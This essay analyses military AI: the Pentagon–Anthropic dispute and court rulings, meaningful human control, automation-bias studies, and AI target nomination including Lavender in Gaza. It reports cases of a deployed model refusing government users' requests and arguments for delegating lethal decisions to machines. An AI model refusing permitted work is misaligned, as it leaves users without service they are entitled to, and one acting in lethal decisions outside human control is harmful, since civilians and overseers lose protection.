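"Any lawful use" removes restrictions that a supplier adds to the law. It does not authorise anything illegal or oblige the armed forces to build autonomous weapons. But a use can be improper without being illegal. A squadron may break no law when it takes its software to the Arctic, repurposes a map or lowers a threshold. Suppliers' terms are one place to set limits on such uses, but under the new policy the armed forces have to set their own.

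The pace of the strategy makes that harder. Hegseth listed testing and certification among the areas in which he wanted to eliminate "blockers", and wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", alignment being the degree to which a model does what people want. One project is to give leading models to three million military and civilian staff, and another is to develop AI agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". With a new model every few months and so many users, someone will use a model for a task it hasn't been tested on. Hegseth would presumably answer that an enemy with better AI also endangers soldiers and civilians, which is true. But the California court noted that the Pentagon and its cloud providers evaluate each new Claude model before approving it for operations.

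### From an ultimatum to two court rulings

At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise he would declare it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because calling the company a supply chain risk implies that Claude endangers national security, while invoking the Act implies that national security depends on it.

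Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving those that depended on it six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply chain designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon relied on two different laws, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

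The courts reached opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, and that the company was not a supply chain risk as defined in the first law, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority took seriously the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the majority thought the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it saw as essential, not over the company's support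 for regulating AI.

The judges also differed on how far Anthropic could interfere with the military's work. Lin stressed that the company had no remote access and that the usage terms were "purely contractual". The Washington majority pointed out that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Both can be true, because a company that can't switch off a deployed model may still have trained it to refuse certain requests. The incident the government kept citing before Lin was such a refusal, but it involved a health agency using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

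For now, the Washington ruling keeps Claude out of military contracts, while Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the order to contractors to cut all ties with Anthropic. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal Lin's decision. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear its case. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

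Neither court decided whether autonomous warfare or mass surveillance would be an improper use of Claude. The Washington majority left the President and the defence secretary to determine "how best to balance the competing risks", which was the closest either court came to saying who should decide.

### Law or contract?

The main argument for leaving limits to law and elected government is accountability. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* says that officials who answer to the President and the American people must make decisions about the conduct of war. Voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. The institute, which backed the government in the Washington case, adds that a supplier that can withhold or set conditions on access to critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage.

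There are also practical reasons not to let suppliers set the limits. A force with five suppliers and five lists of forbidden uses would have to check who made its software before each mission. Suppliers may also lack the secret information that explains why a mission is necessary. And a company's limits may be bad. People who like Anthropic's two exceptions might object if another company used the same power to stop its software from helping to defend a particular ally.

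But "elected government" includes Congress as well as the President and the defence secretary. Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate subcommittee for defence spending, sided with Anthropic on the day of the ban. In his office's *Ranking Member Coons statement on Pentagon–Anthropic dispute* (2026), he called the two limits "commonsense policies". Congress could write them into law. Until it does, leaving the matter to elected government mostly means leaving it to the executive, which is also the customer.

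One argument for contractual limits is that developers know their own models. Amodei told the Pentagon that his proposals came from understanding how Anthropic's models behave and fail, and that he was not second-guessing its expertise in running operations. Manufacturers routinely state the conditions in which their products are safe, and a crane's load limit is not considered a veto over the building site. The customer can also go elsewhere, as Anthropic's lawyer argued in court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move off Claude. Contracts can also respond faster than legislation when a new technology makes an old law inadequate.

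Contractual limits are weak protection, though. Anthropic could not see how the military was using Claude, so it depended on its customer to keep the agreement. A customer that dislikes the terms can buy from a company that sets none, and Hegseth said he had many to choose from. Suppliers also have their own interests. Michael accused Anthropic of using the talks for public relations, and a reputation for caution is valuable to an AI company, although Anthropic also lost business by taking this stand.

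The supplier's claim seems much stronger on reliability than on purpose. If a model's maker reports that the model is not ready to choose targets by itself, the armed forces can run their own tests, but it would be reckless to overrule the maker without doing so. Anthropic has no special expertise in what surveillance a state may carry out on its citizens. Like any firm or person, it may refuse to take part, but that does not give it authority to settle the question for everyone. Its limit on surveillance also protected only Americans, not a German or a Kenyan whose messages an American agency might read.

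Lawmakers would still have to define what they were forbidding, and so far there is little agreement on that. The Pentagon has a directive on autonomy in weapons, but *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a continuing failure to agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Coons described Anthropic's limit as a ban on fully autonomous operations "without a human-enabled off switch". That limit would allow the missile defence on Koch's frigate, which has such a switch. The same system would be forbidden under a ban that used the common definition of an autonomous weapon, which is one that selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it.

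## What counts as human control

An officer who receives a proposed strike every ten seconds and approves each one is in the loop, because no strike goes ahead without a human decision, but a switch that always approved would produce the same result. The commander in Wolfgang Koch's frigate example is at best on the loop for each shot, but probably has more control than the officer, because the commander chose where and when the automatic defence may fire.

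The loop positions describe where a person sits in a process, but not whether that person can affect it. In the Australian Army Research Centre's *Safety, Legal and Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, Zena Assaad, Jessica Dorsey and Neil Renic ask whether armed forces can realistically keep operators from becoming "morally inert actioning devices". Such an operator lacks what is usually called meaningful human control. The term comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where it won wide support before anyone had worked out in detail what it required.

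### Four conditions

A person has meaningful control over a system if they have the information, time, authority and means to change what it does. van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, stress the first two. They work at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, and argue that giving a person a decision without enough time or awareness of the situation amounts to giving them an impossible task. Authority and means matter because a well-informed refusal is useless if nothing follows from it. In the case of the suspected launcher, control could fail in any of four ways:

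- **Information:** The officer sees the label "launcher, 83%" but doesn't know who is near the truck or how the software performs in snow.
- **Time:** The officer has three to five seconds, which is enough to press a button but not to look for a playground.
- **Authority:** The officer must justify every refusal to a superior, but never an approval.
- **Means:** The officer orders the drone to stop, but the enemy is jamming the link.

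Fully meeting one condition does not make up for missing another. For example, an hour to think is little help to an officer whose only evidence is the software's label.

Weak control can also harm the person who is supposed to exercise it. Van Diggelen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that suddenly hands control back to its driver in a difficult situation on a motorway. The driver cannot prevent the crash that follows, but gets the blame for it. Researchers call a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs an impact.

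### Tracking and tracing

The four conditions describe the person. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) add conditions on the system and on the organisation around it. They start from a theory of responsibility for ordinary actions by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which holds that people control an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with severe agoraphobia who cannot go outside to help an injured neighbour fails the first test, because even a strong reason does not change what they do. Someone who acts under brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply both tests to people and machines acting together.

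They call the first condition tracking. A system tracks a fact if its output would change when the fact changed:

1. If children were near the target, the system would report children.
2. If no children were near the target, it would not report any.

Both statements have to hold in a wide range of circumstances, not only in those that came up in testing. One image classifier seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies very well, but it relied on the snow in the background of most wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Launcher-recognition software could have the same flaw if most of its training pictures of launchers came from military parades.

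The system also has to track human reasons. If the commander would spare a target because children are nearby, the system must hold fire when they are. A weapon that detected the children and fired anyway would fail this part of the test. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that no learning system responds correctly every time, so someone has to decide how much reliability is enough for each purpose.

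The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understand what it can do and accept that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects. Drunk drivers may be unable to control the car when they crash, but they are responsible because they chose to drink before driving. Similarly, a commander can be responsible for what a weapon does after launch if they understood the weapon beforehand.

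The same person has to meet both requirements. Suppose the programmers know that their software confuses launchers with construction vehicles, but assume that checking is the commander's job. The commander accepts responsibility for every strike, but has had too little training and thinks the software hardly ever makes mistakes. Although nobody intends harm, the system is not under meaningful human control, because no one person both understands the software's weaknesses and accepts responsibility for the strikes.

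By contrast, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control on this account, and is guilty. Human control is therefore one of several requirements for acceptable use, as population surveillance also shows.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open whose reasons a system should track and which reasons are relevant, so two people could accept the whole theory and still disagree about a particular weapon. The tracing condition also seems too easy to meet if read literally, because an engineer who understands the software and feels responsible for it would satisfy the wording even with no way to stop a strike. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do add that people along the chain should be able and motivated to prevent bad outcomes, which requires authority and means.

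### Control in advance and control in the moment

People disagree about how close to an attack a human decision has to be. Some critics of autonomous weapons, including Peter Asaro, think a human must decide shortly before each attack. The legal scholar Roorda argued that commanders keep enough control if they follow NATO's targeting procedures before launching the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agreed with Roorda that control can be distant in time and space, but doubted that commanders understood such weapons well enough. They cited Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who listed what a general would have to consider, including the weapon's accuracy, the likely presence of civilians, whether the staff could deactivate the weapon immediately, and whether the enemy could take it over.

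Van Diggelen and colleagues explain that both kinds of control have drawbacks. A person who sets rules a day ahead has time to think but does not know exactly what the weapon will encounter, while someone who decides during the attack can know more about the situation but may have no time to consider it. They recommend making as many decisions as possible in advance and keeping the ability to adjust them later.

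Weapons differ in how much a human has decided in advance. A crew that fires a guided torpedo at a particular ship has chosen the target. A crew that lays a naval mine triggered by a certain type of engine noise has not chosen which ship it will sink. People who order an unmanned vessel to "neutralise threats" have not decided what counts as a threat. Van Diggelen and colleagues see no sharp boundary between these cases. One useful test is whether the people who gave the order could have listed the likely targets.

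The TAID Working Group's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), published by the European Defence Agency, describes an invented case in which an operator loses real-time control of an armed drone. She is flying it towards enemy troop carriers, and jamming might cut her link at any time. The drone can track and hit a vehicle by itself, but cannot tell friend from foe because both sides use similar equipment. She therefore keeps the autonomous mode off while flying over her own troops. Near the target, after a teammate has checked that no friendly forces are close, she switches it on and confirms the vehicle she wants to hit. The video cuts out several hundred metres from the target, and the drone completes the attack.

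After the link fails, the drone's operator cannot abort the attack. The working group concludes that the rules for that situation must exist beforehand, an approach it calls "human-before-the-loop". Engineers could make the drone break off whenever it loses contact, but that would defeat the purpose of the autonomous mode, which is to hit the target despite jamming.

The operator had the authority to choose, some time to decide, and good information about where her own side was. But she had little idea how well the software would follow a fast vehicle through dust. The working group suggests giving operators an estimate of the drone's chances in the actual conditions. Operators would also need to know what the drone does if it loses the vehicle, because searching for the same target again is very different from looking for another one.

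### What each mechanism can prevent

An intervention mechanism is a technical or procedural way to limit, override or stop a system. Each mechanism prevents some errors but not others.

| Mechanism | What it can prevent | What it cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on area and duration | Attacks outside the permitted zone or period | Mistaken attacks inside them |
| Limits on target type | Attacks on anything the software recognises as forbidden | Attacks on objects it misclassifies |
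| Approval before action | Strikes that a person recognises as wrong | Errors that look right on the screen, and targets the software missed |
| Veto | The same strikes, if the person reacts in time | Strikes that go ahead because nobody answered |
| Abort | Harm from a weapon already on its way | Harm in the last seconds or after the link fails |
| Warnings of low confidence | Hasty approval of doubtful cases | Mistakes that the software scores as near certain |
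| Logs | Repeated errors, and misuse by people who fear discovery | The first error |
| Withdrawal from service | Further harm from a system with a known fault | Harm already done |

Limits on area and duration are relatively dependable because a weapon can check them with a clock and a position signal, although jamming can interfere with the signal. A limit on target type depends on the recognition software, which may itself be wrong. For example, a rule against attacking construction vehicles does not protect one that the software has mislabelled as a launcher. The safest limits therefore confine a weapon to places with little that it could mistake for a target. Van Diggelen and colleagues suggest, for instance, allowing armed ground robots on open battlefields but not in towns.

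Approval and veto may look alike on a screen, but if an officer is distracted or a link breaks, a strike that needs approval does not happen, while one that only a veto can stop goes ahead. Changing a single software setting can be enough to switch from approval to veto, so the switch deserves as much scrutiny as a change to the weapon.

Approval also takes time. An essay in Ethik und Militär, the German edition of Ethics and Armed Forces, examined a demonstrator that researchers built to explore ethical design for the Future Combat Air System (FCAS). The demonstrator marks a suspected SA-22 launcher in an aerial image, shows a probability of 83%, and highlights what it has classified as the cannon and the radar, and the operator can click for more background. The essay argues that operators who check most of the objects will lose most of the speed they gained from the AI, while those who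 don't check have to trust it.

The invented road with 1,000 vehicles and 20 launchers shows that this objection is only partly right. If a person needs three minutes to examine a vehicle, examining all of them takes 50 hours. Checking only the 16 that the software reports on its strict setting takes 48 minutes, so the force still saves more than 49 hours. But each strike comes three minutes later, which could be fatal if the launcher is about to fire. Careful approval therefore still allows a fast search but rules out an immediate response. It also does not help find the six launchers that the software failed to report.

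Warnings of low confidence help only if the scores are accurate. Among all the objects that the software scores at 83%, about 83% should turn out to be launchers. Scores that were accurate in testing may be wrong in new conditions, and software that has learned to recognise the wrong features can give a wrong identification a high score. Someone also has to choose how low a score triggers the warning. If warnings appear too often, people learn to click them away, but if they are too rare, operators won't be alerted to some doubtful cases. The essay in Ethik und Militär adds that exact percentages might make operators trust the machine more, because a number looks objective.

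Reviewing logs and withdrawing a system from service are slower forms of control. A log showing that an officer approved 40 strikes at three seconds each is good evidence that the approvals involved little scrutiny, but someone has to read it and be willing to act. Withdrawing a system becomes harder as a force comes to depend on it. American agencies were given six months to phase out Claude, which would be a long time to keep using a system that picks out the wrong people.

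### Do people use the control they have?

Most of these mechanisms depend on people noticing that the machine is wrong. Automation bias can lead them to act on a wrong recommendation or to overlook something because the machine did not flag it. Researchers have linked the bias to the 2003 incidents in which Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft. According to the essay in Ethik und Militär, a review by Parasuraman and Manzey found that neither training nor instructions to check the output reliably prevent automation bias, and that it affects teams as well as individuals. Adding a second officer to approve each strike may therefore help less than one would expect.

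*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment with a military task. It surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and France. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They did this ten times, after five practice rounds. In most rounds, they then received advice described as coming from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct, and whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing.

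People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the rate was 20% for people with the least experience and knowledge of AI, 25% for those with a little more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn concluded that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this.

But changing an answer isn't necessarily a sign of bias, because the rate includes people who accepted correct advice. The participants also had good reason to want help, since they got an average of 2.65 out of five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing. Few people were at the top of the knowledge scale, so the fall to 16% is less certain than the size of the survey suggests.

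More worrying for human control, the description of the AI mattered little. After accounting for other factors, people followed an algorithm described as extensively tested more often than one described as still in testing, but by less than two percentage points. Telling operators that a system is unproven may not make them much more careful.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) made the stakes more explicit. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, half marked as enemies and half as civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to remember which kind it was. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children,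 and the robot had told them that it could be wrong.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, from a university | 423, online |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Changed their answer when the robot agreed | 1% | 2% |
| Correct at first | 72% | 65% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

A humanlike appearance made little difference. In the second experiment, people deferred to the "robot" in 65% of disagreements even when it was a plain machine that showed its verdict in a text box.

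These rates look much higher than the 23% in Horowitz and Kahn's nine-country survey, at least partly because that survey also counted rounds in which the adviser agreed with the participant. Those must have been about half of all rounds. If nearly all changes came in the rounds with disagreement, people gave way in up to 46% of them.

The participants' accuracy fell for a simple reason. Let *a* be the chance that the person is right and *m* the chance that the machine is right. If there are only two possible answers and the errors are independent, the chance that the machine is right when the two disagree is:

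*m*(1 − *a*) / [*m*(1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *m*)]

For a person who is right 72% of the time and a machine that guesses, this comes to 28%, so following the robot was worse than tossing a coin. The participants could not have known this, because they never learned whether an answer was correct. They also felt unsure of their own memories and, on average, rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Deferring to an apparently competent adviser in that position is not foolish. Holbrook and colleagues mainly showed what happens when people have authority, time and means but no information about reliability, and showed less about human weakness. They did not intend the task to resemble how armed forces identify targets.

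None of these participants had been recruited as soldiers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public, and found the military group less prone to automation bias and better calibrated in its views of AI. The paper describes this as the first direct experimental evidence on the bias in a military population. The result is encouraging, but the Academy trains future officers, and the paper recommends similar experiments with non-commissioned officers and officers later in their careers. It also warns that decisions at the top could lead a force to use flawed AI even if its operators show no bias.

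In a Dutch trial by Van Diggelen and colleagues, eight soldiers walked on a treadmill through a virtual town after an explosion, working with unarmed, dog-shaped robots. Several said that control mattered but that constant approvals should not add to their workload. They also felt less in control when a robot was out of sight and they did not know what it was doing. Eight people are too few to measure how well anyone exercised control, but their comments support setting more of the rules in advance.

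Human control can fail before a decision reaches the person meant to make it. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, recounts a CNN report that the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship during the war with Iran because it believed the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. The belief came from an "entirely false" report by an analyst who had used AI. Military planes were in the air before someone discovered the mistake. Keating calls this a textbook case of automation bias. That is plausible but uncertain, because CNN did not establish how the analyst had used the AI. Whatever the cause, a commander approving the operation would have had the authority and means to stop it, but no reason to. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad analysts have always hidden uncertainty, and that AI makes it easier to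 be confident without seeing where the data came from.

People sometimes overrule machines. Keating mentions Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a computerised warning of an American missile launch was false and did not pass it on. But Petrov knew the warning came from a computer, whereas a commander who reads an analyst's report may not know that AI had any part in it.

### When the machine is faster or more accurate

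Keith Dear of Fujitsu argued that human control may sometimes make the outcome worse if people are slow and easily misled. He was speaking on a panel covered in Computer Weekly's *Military AI caught in tension between speed and control*. He said that armed forces can test an AI on the law of armed conflict as they test a soldier, and that once it does better than the soldier, "it becomes unethical not to delegate authority to the machine". He expects war to become too fast for human decisions, as stock trading has, and called insisting on a person in the loop "a choice to lose". Major General Rupert Jones told the same panel that the side that decides faster can gain momentum even if its decisions are imperfect.

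The point about accuracy is sound but limited. Suppose the machine is right 90% of the time and the officer 72%. By the formula above, the machine is right in 78% of their disagreements. Accuracy would fall from 90% to 72% if the officer overrode the machine whenever they disagreed, but would rise to about 97% if the officer overrode it only when it was wrong. Human control is worth having in this example only if the officer has some independent way to recognise the machine's mistakes, such as a second sensor or local knowledge.

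But overall accuracy is a poor measure for strikes, because the two errors are not equally bad. Firing at a construction vehicle kills its driver, while holding fire on a launcher leaves a threat in place. An officer whose only power is to refuse will miss some launchers but can never add a wrongful strike. That may be a good trade-off when the launcher poses no immediate threat, and a terrible one when it is about to shoot down an aircraft. Dear said the machine would have a lower rate of false negatives, which in targeting usually means missed targets, but civilians have more reason to care about false positives.

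It is also unclear how anyone could show that a machine was better at all the legal tests. Testers can check whether an object was a launcher. For proportionality, which asks whether the expected civilian deaths would be excessive, they have no established correct answers, so they could only compare the machine's judgements with people's. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist on the same panel, replied to Dear that replacing human judgement would require extremely robust and up-to-date data, and that many current systems are not good enough. Her doubts about quality may become outdated as AI improves, but testers would still have no correct answers for proportionality.

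The argument from speed is strongest for missile defence. Van Diggelen and colleagues describe Goalkeeper, a naval gun system that can fire by itself at fast incoming missiles. Crews use this mode in open water, where targets are easy to identify and falling debris does less harm. Requiring a person to approve each shot could let a missile sink the ship without protecting anyone. Commanders can still exercise meaningful control in advance if they understand the system.

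A force need not delegate every decision that a machine can make faster. Stock exchanges can halt trading and cancel some mistaken trades, but nobody can undo a missile strike. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate targets (Oliverio, 2026). Dear would treat this gap in speed as a reason to remove the human. But many targets, such as a bridge or a headquarters, will still be there in an hour, so a force could instead take the extra minutes to authenticate them.

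Schwarz also pointed out that people are more likely to trust a machine's decision when they have less time to overrule it. Speed therefore weakens human control, which then makes the human look unnecessary. An officer who gets three seconds for each approval will add almost nothing to the machine's decisions, and a force could cite that record as proof that it doesn't need officers. A fair comparison would give the officer enough time and information to do the job, and would count any harm caused by the delay as well as the mistakes the officer caught.

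## Recognising and nominating targets

Human control depends on an independent check of the software's output. This is hard to arrange for software that recognises targets, because the same software produces much of what the operator sees.

Before a strike, software can identify an object, for example as a launcher (recognition), predict what the object or the people in it might do (threat assessment), or propose people or places to strike (target nomination). The FCAS list of eight uses includes recognition and threat assessment but not target nomination. However, software that identified objects, ranked them by threat and showed the crew the highest-ranked ones would in effect be nominating targets.

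All of these tools count as decision support as long as a person makes the decision. In March 2026, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, confirmed that it was using AI in the war with Iran and stressed that humans made the final targeting decisions. But Oliverio reported that witnesses at the congressional hearing in September said human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

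### How advice settles a decision

A recommendation can decide the outcome even when nobody has to follow it, partly because it directs people's attention. If software flags 16 vehicles out of 1,000, an analyst examines those 16 and never considers the other 984. An officer who rejects a recommendation also bears the burden of explaining why. Uncertainty can also disappear from the record when one program passes its results to another. If the first program scores an object as 55% likely to be a launcher and the second shows it on a map simply as a launcher, the commander reading the map has no reason to suspect that the identification was uncertain.

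In *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), Anneken, Burkart, Jeschke and colleagues describe a system that would also answer the legal question. They work for the German sensor manufacturer Hensoldt and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB. In their scenario, an operator watches a town from a vehicle on high ground while an AI assistant sends messages in a chat window. The assistant reports that an enemy armoured vehicle has stopped near a school. When the operator asks whether the vehicle is now an eligible target, the assistant says no, because of the school. A second assistant is following a hostile convoy. It predicts where an attack would not harm civilians or protected buildings, and reports when the convoy has passed that point and become a valid target. The operator then "verifies this and approves the target".

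The operator formally makes the decision, but the assistant has found the convoy, assessed the threat, interpreted the rules of engagement and picked the place and time. Anneken and colleagues do not explain how the operator verifies any of this while also dealing with the vehicle at the school. If the operator does so by looking at a map the assistant has drawn, they are checking the assistant's claims against its own output. This seems close to what the Data Ethics Commission called an algorithm-driven decision.

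The advice also protects people in this scenario. When a drone finds wounded soldiers beside the vehicle at the school, the assistant reports that there is no valid target, which a stressed operator might have missed. But a wrong answer would appear in the same chat window and look just as authoritative. Anneken and colleagues suggest that a language model could look up the relevant rules, but warn that outdated or incorrect documents could lead to inappropriate suggestions.

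Summers (2026) distinguishes targeting AI from earlier weapons in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*. A fire-and-forget missile carries out a decision a person has already made, whereas targeting AI "reaches the verdict itself, faster than anyone can question it". This description fits the convoy fairly well, but it overstates the effect of software that only draws a box around a truck.

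### A whaling boat seen from a submarine

Anneken and colleagues also describe a scenario at sea in which the human check succeeds. A submarine is on a surveillance mission in waters where an enemy warship is unlikely but possible. An officer watches the periscope image with the help of software that finds and classifies vessels.

1. The software draws boxes around three vessels. It labels two as civilian but cannot classify the third, so it marks that one in red and displays a warning.
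2. The screen shows the scores for both possible labels. It also shows what a wrong choice could mean, which is harm to the submarine in one case and harm to civilians in the other.
3. The officer clicks a button to analyse the problem, and the system logs the click.
4. Coloured overlays show which parts of the image raised each score. A side panel gives the vessel's range, course and speed, and simulates both possibilities. A fishing boat on this course might collide with the submarine, while a warship on the same course would appear to be attacking.
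5. The officer sees that the front of the boat raised the military score, zooms in, and recognises a harpoon for hunting whales. The vessel is a fishing boat, and the officer orders the submarine to dive so that the two do not collide.

To show that this was technically realistic, the researchers ran a real classifier on a photograph of a whaling ship chosen for the purpose. "Training ship", which they treated as civilian, scored highest, at 28%. "Patrol boat", a military class, came second at 20%. The harpoon raised the military score, and the rigging raised the civilian one.

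If the system had acted on the higher score, it would have treated the boat as civilian and left it alone. That would have been right only by luck, because a whaling ship is neither a training ship nor a patrol boat. If a slight change in the light or angle had reversed the two scores, the system would have treated the boat as a patrol boat. Since the boat was close and heading for the submarine, the threat analysis would then have predicted an attack, and an automatic response could have killed a fishing crew. Anneken and colleagues acknowledge this danger and warn of a "fatal misinterpretation" if the user could not override the system. The opposite error is also dangerous, because the submarine might not have defended itself against a real patrol boat that scored 28% as a training ship.

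Taking the highest score is also a poor rule because the two labels together account for only 48%. The researchers had trained the classifier on the 20 most common classes in a Jane's database of fighting ships, so if its scores added up to 100%, as they do in most such classifiers, the other 18 classes accounted for the remaining 52%. If those classes had equal scores of about 2.9% and 11 of them were military, adding them to the military label would bring the military total to about 52%. The highest-scoring label would still be civilian, but on the software's own figures the vessel would be more likely to be military than not. "Training ship" is also a doubtful stand-in for "civilian", because navies have training ships.

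The officer had time and a zoom lens and, unlike the classifier, knew what a harpoon is for. Diving was also harmless, and it would probably have been a sensible first move against a patrol boat too, so the officer could act before being sure what the vessel was. Many targeting decisions offer no such option, and if the classifier had made its mistake with higher confidence, it would have triggered no warning.

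### Predicting what people will do

Someone can often check afterwards whether software identified an object correctly. A threat assessment is harder to check, because if a force attacks people after software predicted that they would attack first, nobody finds out whether they would have done so.

In another scenario by Anneken and colleagues, an airborne sensor monitors the surroundings of a military camp. People appear as little more than moving dots at that distance, so the software assesses them by their number, speed and direction. It detects a group approaching the inner perimeter and classifies them as people with high confidence, but their activity is uncertain. "Playing" and "running" get similar scores, and the score for "digging" is only somewhat lower. The officer points a camera at the group and sees children playing. The system then recommends asking the local police to escort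 them away.

At the same time, a fast vehicle turns towards the camp. A second camera shows that it is a truck carrying armed people, and the system raises the threat level and recommends stronger countermeasures. The scenario reasonably treats the truck as the genuine threat, but a truck full of local police, or of friendly soldiers escaping an ambush, could have the same speed, direction and weapons. The officer might know about them from the radio when the software does not. The design allows for this by letting the officer wait, act early or reject the recommendation.

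Without the cameras, the officer would have had no more information about the children than the software had. A sensible rule for threat assessment would therefore require a second source before any use of force, except when delay would be deadly.

### How a good classifier can produce a bad list

Searching a whole population for targets adds a statistical problem. A system can classify nearly everyone correctly and still produce a list of mostly civilians. The following example is invented.

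An area has 100,000 inhabitants, of whom 1,000 are combatants. The software flags 90% of the combatants, but also 5% of everyone else.

| | Combatants | Civilians | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 4,950 | 5,850 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 94,050 | 94,150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Only 900 of the 5,850 flagged people, about 15%, are combatants. Yet the software classified 94,950 of the 100,000 inhabitants correctly, so its supplier could truthfully call it 95% accurate. Most of the flagged people are civilians because civilians outnumber combatants by 99 to one, so wrongly flagging just 5% of them adds 4,950 people to the list.

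Let *p* be the share of combatants in the population, *s* the share of combatants that the software flags, and *f* the share of civilians that it flags. The share of flagged people who are combatants is:

*sp* / [*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)]

With *p* = 1%, *s* = 90% and *f* = 5%, this gives the 15% in the example. To make nine out of ten flags correct, engineers would have to cut *f* to about 0.1%, a fiftieth of its original value. Using the same software in a place where 10% of people are combatants would raise the share of correct flags to 67%. Results from a front line are therefore a poor guide to the system's performance in a city.

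A second check can help a great deal if it is independent. If it has the same error rates as the first and the force keeps only the people flagged by both, about 810 combatants and 248 civilians remain, so 77% of those still listed are combatants. But a second check that uses the same phone records may repeat the same mistakes and remove hardly anyone. An officer who nearly always agrees with the list will also remove few people. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could approve all 5,850 people in 32.5 hours. Spending half an hour on each would take 2,925 hours.

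A list on which 15% of the people are combatants can still be useful for deciding whom to investigate further, because combatants are 15 times as common on it as in the population. Using it to choose whom to kill would be indefensible. A real system might have much lower error rates, or start with a narrower group than everyone in the area. If so, the armed force should be able to state how many people on its list are combatants, and how it knows.

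### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

The Israeli army has used two systems of this kind in Gaza. The Gospel reviews surveillance data and recommends buildings and equipment as targets to an analyst, who can pass them on or reject them. Lavender lists people and has linked tens of thousands of Palestinian men to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

In 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported, based on interviews with six intelligence officers, that the Israeli army's AI system Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the Gaza war. According to the investigation, the army knew from a sample that about one in ten had been marked by mistake, but some officers spent only about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The outlets also reported that the army routinely allowed strikes on suspected militants to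 kill between 5 and 20 civilians each, and often bombed the suspects at home with their families.

The army denied this. It said that Lavender is merely a database for cross-checking intelligence, that analysts examine targets independently, and that the army assesses every strike to limit civilian harm. It also denied having any policy "to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes".

Both sides agree that software helped the army find targets and that people approved them, but they disagree about what the approval involved. If the officers' account is correct, one person could have gone through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 working days. The army has not published the records that would settle this, such as how long each approval took, how many flagged people it attacked, and how often its analysts rejected a name. Outsiders also do not know how many of the deaths would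 have happened without the software, since people decide how many civilians an army is willing to kill.

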